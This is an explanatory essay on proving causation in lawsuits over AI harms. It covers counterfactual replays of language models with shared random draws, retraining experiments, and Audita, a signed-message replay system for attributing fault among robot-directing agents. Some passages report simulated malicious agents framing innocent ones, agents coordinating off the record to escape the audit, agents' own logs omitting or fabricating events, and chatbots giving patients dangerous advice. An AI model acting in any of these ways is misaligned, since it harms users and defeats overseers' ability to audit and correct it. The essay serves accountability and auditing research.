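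Wagner (2024), in *Causal AI*, similarly distinguishes forward-looking causation, or how likely a kind of act is to cause a kind of harm, from backward-looking causation, or whether a particular act caused a particular harm. Tort law requires an answer to the backward-looking question, but Wagner expects advances in causal modelling to help mainly with the forward-looking one. Experts have to estimate PN, a backward-looking quantity, from forward-looking data, which is why they so often end up with a range.

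The objection is too broad, because evidence about individuals usually rests on groups as well. The expert in *Doull* who testified that an earlier diagnosis would have made no difference had to rely on what happens to other patients. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* points out that a group's figure applies to someone drawn at random from that group. Once the court has read Nadia's conversation, it can no longer treat her as a random patient, so the figure should be a starting point that other evidence can raise or lower.

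It would be unfair to reject statistical evidence when only the defendant could have kept better evidence, because a developer that deleted the old version of its system and the logs would then be safer from liability than one that saved them.

Courts could avoid the all-or-nothing result by awarding each patient her loss multiplied by PN, much as some do for a lost chance of recovery. A developer would then pay the right total across the 100 cases. But the court would need an exact value for PN, and it may only have a range of 25% to 100%. Under the ordinary standard of proof, it doesn't need an exact value, because the plaintiff wins if the lower limit is above 50%.

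### Holding the random draws fixed

Some computer scientists try to answer the question about Nadia directly, by running the other model with the same randomness. Most of them use a Gumbel-max model. A language model gives a score to every possible next fragment of text, or token. The sampling software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, the software picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. An expert can then add the same random numbers to a different model's scores and see what it would have written.

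In a simplified version, the software draws one number between 0 and 100. The careless model gives a dangerous reply if the number is below 40, and the careful model does so if it is below 30. Knowing the number drawn in Nadia's conversation would show whether careful training would have changed the reply she got, rather than how it would affect patients like her in general. If the number was 35, the careful model would have given her a safe reply, but if it was 12, both models would have given a dangerous one.

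But the answer depends on how the software turns numbers into replies. Suppose the careful model gave a dangerous reply when the number was above 70. Its rate would still be 30%, but a draw of 12 would produce a safe reply. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give a similar example and explain that data cannot distinguish between such mechanisms. They prefer Gumbel-max for its counterfactual stability, which means the outcome changes only if some other outcome has become relatively more likely.

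They also prove that stability implies monotonicity when there are only two outcomes. So if the choice is between a safe reply and a dangerous one, an expert who averages over all the possible draws will always get the lower limit, here 25%. In such a case the method builds in the assumption that most favours the developer, even though it sounds neutral.

An expert can read a system's sampling code, an advantage that software has over medicine. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the default sampler in PyTorch, a popular programming library, is a Gumbel-max model. If the developer used it, the expert doesn't have to guess how the system produced the original reply. The expert must still assume that a careful developer would have used the same sampler and got the same random draws. That assumption fits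 the but-for test, which changes only the breach.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues ran different models on the same random draws to compare them fairly, and sometimes needed 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. Sharing the draws changes which replies the expert pairs together, but not how often each model gives a particular reply. The rates of 40% and 30% do not determine that pairing. The models must also share a vocabulary of tokens, and a model from another developer may use a different one.

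Someone also has to save the random draws. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) do this with little overhead by storing the state of the random number generator at each token. Storing one seed for the whole conversation may not be enough, because the draws no longer line up if the new input is longer or shorter. If nobody saved the draws, the method of Ravfogel and colleagues can infer which random numbers are consistent with the text, but many sets of numbers are, so the answer is again a probability.

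Even with the right draws, two replies can soon differ widely. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, changed her name to Maeve, and regenerated the rest with the same draws. The new story began the same way but ended happily instead of sadly. Once the texts differ, each draw selects from different possible continuations, so it becomes unclear what "the same luck" means.

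The problem is worse for agents. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If it had met a lion instead, option 2 would have meant facing the lion. A method that works on tokens makes option 2 more likely with the lion, although the agent's first choice was cautious. Pona and colleagues therefore carry over the meaning of the action, such as "cautious", and look for actions in the new situation that fit it. Their method only needs samples of the model's output, so a plaintiff could use it without seeing the weights. But someone has to choose the categories, and using "cautious" rather than "obedient" might favor one side in a lawsuit.

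An expert can also report a range instead of choosing one mechanism. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) calculates such ranges for step-by-step decisions with a fixed list of situations and actions. Without further assumptions the range is often 0 to 100%, so the paper assumes stability and a form of monotonicity. Its follow-up, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), also accounts for uncertainty in rates estimated from limited data. It looks for the fewest changes to an agent's actions that would have led to a better expected result under every model in the range. A court could use such a finding only if it accepted assumptions much like the one that Nadia and the developer dispute.

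### Old versions and new training runs

To measure p1, an expert has to run the version that Nadia used. If the developer has deleted it, old logs may be the only evidence of how often it failed. The developer therefore needs to keep the weights, the standing instructions and filters, the sampler's settings and any stored memory.

Measuring p0 also requires the training data and code, and money to retrain the model. The cost depends on the stage of training in which the breach occurred. If the developer was careless in a short final stage, an expert can start from a copy of the model saved just before it. If the unreliable advice was in the data for the first and longest stage, the expert would have to repeat nearly all of the training. Training a much smaller model would be cheaper, but its errors might not resemble those of the original.

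One retrained model is not enough, because chance in training affects the result. Suppose the saved careless model harms 40% of patients like Nadia. Half of all careful training runs produce a model that harms 5%, and the other half produce one that harms 35%. An expert who retrained only once would put the lower limit at 87.5% with the better model or 12.5% with the worse one. The correct figure, based on the average rate of 20%, is 50%, just short of what Nadia needs. Either side could retrain several times and show the court only the most favorable run, so a judge should fix the number of runs in advance and require the parties to disclose all of them.

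The expert also has to sample each model enough times. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures how often a language model behaves in a certain way by sampling 30 responses, or 10 when cheaper data is needed. That may be enough for common behaviour, but if a model gives a dangerous reply once in 1,000 responses on average, a sample of 30 has only about a 3% chance of including one.

If Nadia complains about testing rather than training, her case depends on more steps. Suppose proper tests had an 80% chance of revealing the fault, the developer had a 70% chance of then retraining the model, and retraining had a 75% chance of sparing her. The probability that proper testing would have spared her is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75, or 42%. If the court treats ignoring a bad test result as a further breach, it can assume that the developer would have retrained the model, and the probability rises to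 60%.

Nadia's conversation was short. In a long one, a different reply would have led the user to write different messages, so an expert cannot simply feed the saved ones to another model. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, study a similar problem by asking what would have happened if a mobile network's operator had given different instructions to the agent that configures the network. They know the agent's random draws but have to infer the network's from a simplified simulator. Their estimates of data speeds had about half the average error of a fresh run on the "real" network. They could check this only because that network was itself a simulation, which they could rerun with the same random seed. An expert cannot rerun a teenager's seven months of conversations with a chatbot in this way.

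An expert could use another language model to play the user, but a court would have little reason to trust the simulated replies as evidence of how one troubled person would have responded. Data from real users are better evidence, especially if the company moved randomly chosen users to a new version a month before the rest. The difference in harm between the two groups then includes every way people responded to the change, so the comparison gives p1 and p0 for whole relationships rather than single replies. The comparison works only for versions the company released, so it suits a claim that a particular update was careless better than a claim that the company should have trained a model it never made.

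## Audita: replaying a recorded incident to find its causes

To test whether one of several AI agents' commands caused an accident, an expert can replay the incident without that command and see whether the accident still happens. The companies must have kept good enough records, but the expert may not need to retrain anything. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that does this. Du and Chen, engineers at Duke University, designed the system mainly for factories and warehouses where language models direct robots from several companies.

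### From the record to the verdict

Suppose a planning agent sends a robot cart down a corridor where a worker is walking. A supervising agent has a duty to order a halt when a sensor detects a person, but it does nothing, and the cart hits the worker.

Under Audita, every message between agents carries its author's digital signature, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, and the effect it should have. The system rejects any command that cites no earlier message, and the recipient of each message signs a receipt. At regular intervals, the system condenses the latest messages into a short code and shares it with everyone who has a stake in the record, such as the robot's maker, the factory and the insurer. If someone later alters or deletes a message, the record will no longer match the code.

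After an accident, the operator defines the harm as a condition that can be checked against the record, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person. Audita follows the citations back from the moment when the condition was met to find the messages that led to it. It then discards any command that did not contribute to the harm. If a third agent had ordered the cart to speed up while its controls were locked, Audita would discard that order, like agent B's rejected order in the warehouse flood.

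Audita grades the remaining messages and any required actions that nobody took, using the modified Halpern–Pearl definition and the degree of responsibility from the warehouse example. Finally, it reruns the incident with each suspected cause changed, and reports the cause only if the change lowers the risk of harm by an agreed margin.

The verdict lists duty, breach, causation and harm separately for each party. In the cart example, the supervising agent breached its duty and was a cause. The planning agent was a cause but breached no duty, assuming its rules allowed the route. The agent that ordered the locked cart to speed up breached a duty but did not cause the harm. *Doull*, where the jury found negligence but no causation, shows why a court needs to make these findings separately.

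Du and Chen prove that Audita finds the same causes as the NESS test if an incident is monotone, meaning that adding a command or an omission never prevents the harm. The proof starts from the smallest sets of actual events that were each enough for the harm. Preventing the harm requires removing at least one event from every set. A smallest group that includes an event from every set is a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition. An event belongs to some such group exactly when it belongs to one of the original sets, which is the NESS test for a cause. When two orders would each have flooded the storeroom, each order is a set by itself, so the smallest group contains both.

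A halt order can break the monotone condition, because it may prevent one collision and cause another. In one of Du and Chen's simulated attacks, a justified halt delays a robot, which then meets a worker on the way back. The proof also covers only which events are causes, since NESS does not rank causes by degree.

### Deleting a command or correcting it

In Du and Chen's simulated factory, the replay deletes a suspect command, whereas the but-for test replaces a careless command with a careful one. Suppose an agent orders a parked cart to drive at 2 metres per second where the limit is 1, and the cart hits someone. Without the order the cart stays parked, so the order is a cause. The order also breaches the speed limit, so Audita's rules count the agent as culpable. But if the cart would have hit the same person just as hard at 1 metre per second, the breach made no difference, and the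 agent's company should defeat a negligence claim.

Du and Chen already have the tools to fix this. For an omission, they insert the halt the rules required. To check whether one agent has framed another, they replay the suspect's conduct against a declared standard of proper conduct. A court should ask for the same kind of replay of every careless command.

### Maths problems and simulated accidents

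The first experiments used a team of language-model agents solving school maths problems. A planner divided up the work, three solvers answered, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen injected faults into 1,440 runs, 145 of which counted as harmful incidents. They compared Audita with a language-model judge, which reads the log and identifies a culprit. Each method's error was the total gap between its grades and the true grades. Audita's error was 0.159 and the judge's was 0.589.

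In almost all of these incidents, a solver's mistake and the aggregator's failure to stop it were joint causes. The paper reports the share as 95–98% across three sets of runs, but its counts (56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41) work out to 98%, 91% and 95%.

The comparison is biased towards Audita, because Du and Chen calculated the true grades from the same definitions and duties that Audita uses, while the judge could name only one culprit. The judge was also an open model from 2024, Qwen2.5-72B. When Du and Chen removed the duty rules from Audita, its error rose to 0.408, the same as that of an existing method that changes one step at a time. So Audita's advantage over that method came from knowing each agent's duties, rather than from a better definition of causation.

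For the second set of experiments, Du and Chen built CulpaBench, a simulated factory with accidents modelled partly on 42 public records of real ones. Audita's error was zero on every type of accident. The true answers came from separate code applying the same definition, so this result shows that Audita computes its definition correctly, but not that the definition is the right one for a court.

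None of the 42 accidents in the records was overdetermined. Whenever several things had gone wrong, all of them were needed for the harm, so the but-for test would have identified each one. Du and Chen took their overdetermined cases from legal and philosophical writing instead. If these records are typical, courts will need the more elaborate definitions less often than the benchmark suggests.

In 300 simulated accidents, an outside event caused the harm and no agent was responsible. The language-model judges named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Audita never named one, but that result was almost guaranteed, because no command led to the harm and Audita had nothing to grade. The judges' result matters more in practice, because a company can easily paste a log into a chatbot and ask who was at fault. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) found a similar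 tendency in GPT-4.1 Mini, which blamed the first agent in a chain in 95% of the cases where something had been left out.

Judges also tend to overlook an agent that did nothing. In 74 further accidents, a robot started up during maintenance because nobody had ordered the required halt. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67–100% of runs unless the list of candidates included the agent that had done nothing.

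### Who writes the duties

Du and Chen then changed the standard of duty but not the causal facts, which reversed the finding of culpability in 69.8% of cases. The calculation therefore cannot replace a court's judgment about what care required, because it needs that judgment as an input. The operator may have written the list of duties before the accident, and an operator with a short list will rarely breach it. In negligence, a company's own rules are evidence of what care required, but they are not conclusive.

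An agent can follow every rule on even a well-written list, reason consistently and still reach a wrong answer that hurts someone. Du and Chen prove that no standard based only on the record can clear all rule-following agents and also catch every harmful wrong answer, unless it includes a way to work out the right answer. They choose to clear the agent in such cases, which fits negligence but not strict liability.

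The causal grades can mislead a jury that sees them without the findings on breach. In each of 600 simulated incidents, a malicious agent made the harm depend on an innocent agent, for example by misbehaving only if the innocent agent sent a particular routine message. The innocent agent was therefore a but-for cause every time and received the highest grade, but Audita never found it in breach.

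### Earlier attempts to find the culprit

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, each marked with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method tested identified the agent 53.5% of the time and the step 14.2% of the time. Nobody can rerun these logs, so Du and Chen tested a reduced version of Audita that only reads them. It identified the agent in 40.8% of cases, slightly below the 41–51% for language-model judges, so Audita has no clear advantage without replay.

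A larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, identifies the decisive step without relying on human opinion. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's builders injected one error into each of thousands of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. But the injected errors leave traces in the text. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that looked only at the words in each step, without comparing steps. It found the error in all 311 runs of one system, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found it in 56–59%. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's answers scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the text after the error changed.

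A court should therefore be wary of an expert whose tool has a near-perfect benchmark score, because the tool may have learned how researchers plant errors. Audita's maths failures also came from planted faults. Replay offers some protection because it tests what happens without a step rather than how the step looks.

### Replaying a system that has changed

An exact replay needs the same model weights, software versions and random seeds as the original run. Du and Chen also had to run replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because handling several requests together changes how the computer rounds numbers. If the agent keeps learning, the expert needs a copy of it saved at the time of the accident.

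When another company hosts the model, an expert usually cannot control these conditions and has to compare how often the harm occurs with and without the suspected cause. If the expert runs n replays of each kind and accepts an error rate of α, Audita requires the observed drop in risk to exceed the agreed margin by

2√(ln(4/α) / 2n)

With 100 replays and an error rate of 5%, that is about 30 percentage points. If the harm recurs in only 1% of replays, confirming a cause would take about 88,000 replays of each kind, even with no margin. A cause can also pass this check without meeting the civil standard of proof. With enough replays and a small margin, a drop in risk from 40% to 30% would pass, although the same rates were not enough for Nadia to win.

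Even with full control of the software, a replay can differ from the original run without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a test environment at 24 points and restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. An expert therefore can't show that replays match the accident just by showing that they agree with one another.

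How closely a court should require a replay to match the original depends on the dispute. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed agent runs. With the declared settings, 42 replays matched the originals on every check, and 68 did when they reset the random number generator before each step. Most of the extra mismatches under the declared settings were in the printed login expiry times. Comparing only stored data and test results reduced the gap between the two methods from 26 runs to four. A different expiry time would hardly matter in a lawsuit over a collision, unless an agent had reacted to it.

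A replay that shows no effect can also mislead, because the changed step may still have influenced the decision. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) constructs an example in which one step influences a decision both directly and through a later step. In about one run in ten, the two influences cancel exactly, so changing the first step seems to do nothing. This cannot happen in Audita's monotone incidents, but it could when one agent both recommends an action and triggers a safety check on it.

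Audita also assumes that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the record, Audita could no longer detect 0.157 of the responsibility, though it did not assign responsibility to the wrong agents. Two agents that adjust to the same water level, or learn from each other's behaviour, could influence each other without exchanging a message.

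Of the cases discussed earlier, the three companies' drainage pumps fit Audita best, because a signed record would have shown how much water each agent released. The chatbot deaths fit badly because a replay can't reproduce the reactions of the person who read the messages. Du and Chen exclude harm that builds up without occurring at a definite moment, which rules out K.G.M.'s claim. Where the alleged breach is careless training, a replay can show that an agent's order caused the accident, but not what a better-trained agent would have ordered.

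### Before a court could rely on it

A court would first need to know that the record is complete. Signatures show who wrote an entry and whether anyone has changed it, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that they cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. It cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications. When the agent's own software kept the log, tamper-evident sealing caught none of them, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28. Audita's receipts help when the sender and the recipient belong to different companies, but less so when one company runs both.

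In July 2026 the EU postponed its requirement to keep such logs, which Du and Chen describe as already in force. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, the rules for high-risk systems will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products, which would include many robots, from 2 August 2028. Mahale writes that the AI Act sets no minimum content for the logs of most high-risk systems and requires companies to keep them for only six months. A court may need them much later than that, since the *Benavides* trial took place six years after the crash.

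An expert who presented Audita's findings in an American federal court would have to satisfy Rule 702, which requires reliable methods, reliably applied to the facts. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* sets out a proposed Rule 707 that would apply the same requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. The law firm Proskauer reports that the responsible committee sent the proposal back for more study in June 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says it is more than three years from taking effect. The delay matters little for Audita, because few parties would want to explain a replay to a jury without an expert.

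Reliability is the harder requirement to meet. Du and Chen have published their code, so an opponent could check the calculation, but they have tested the method only on maths problems and in a simulator. The zero error rate in those tests does not establish the error rate in a real warehouse. The time needed to search for causes also roughly doubles with each extra event. The search took 62 seconds for 14 events, and at that rate 30 events would take about 47 days.

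A judge could still let an expert testify that the cart did not hit the worker when the incident was rerun without this order, if the expert had measured how closely the replay matched the original run. This testimony is much like the crash re-enactments in *Benavides*. The judge should be more reluctant to let the jury see the finding of culpability, which depends on a list of duties that no court has approved.
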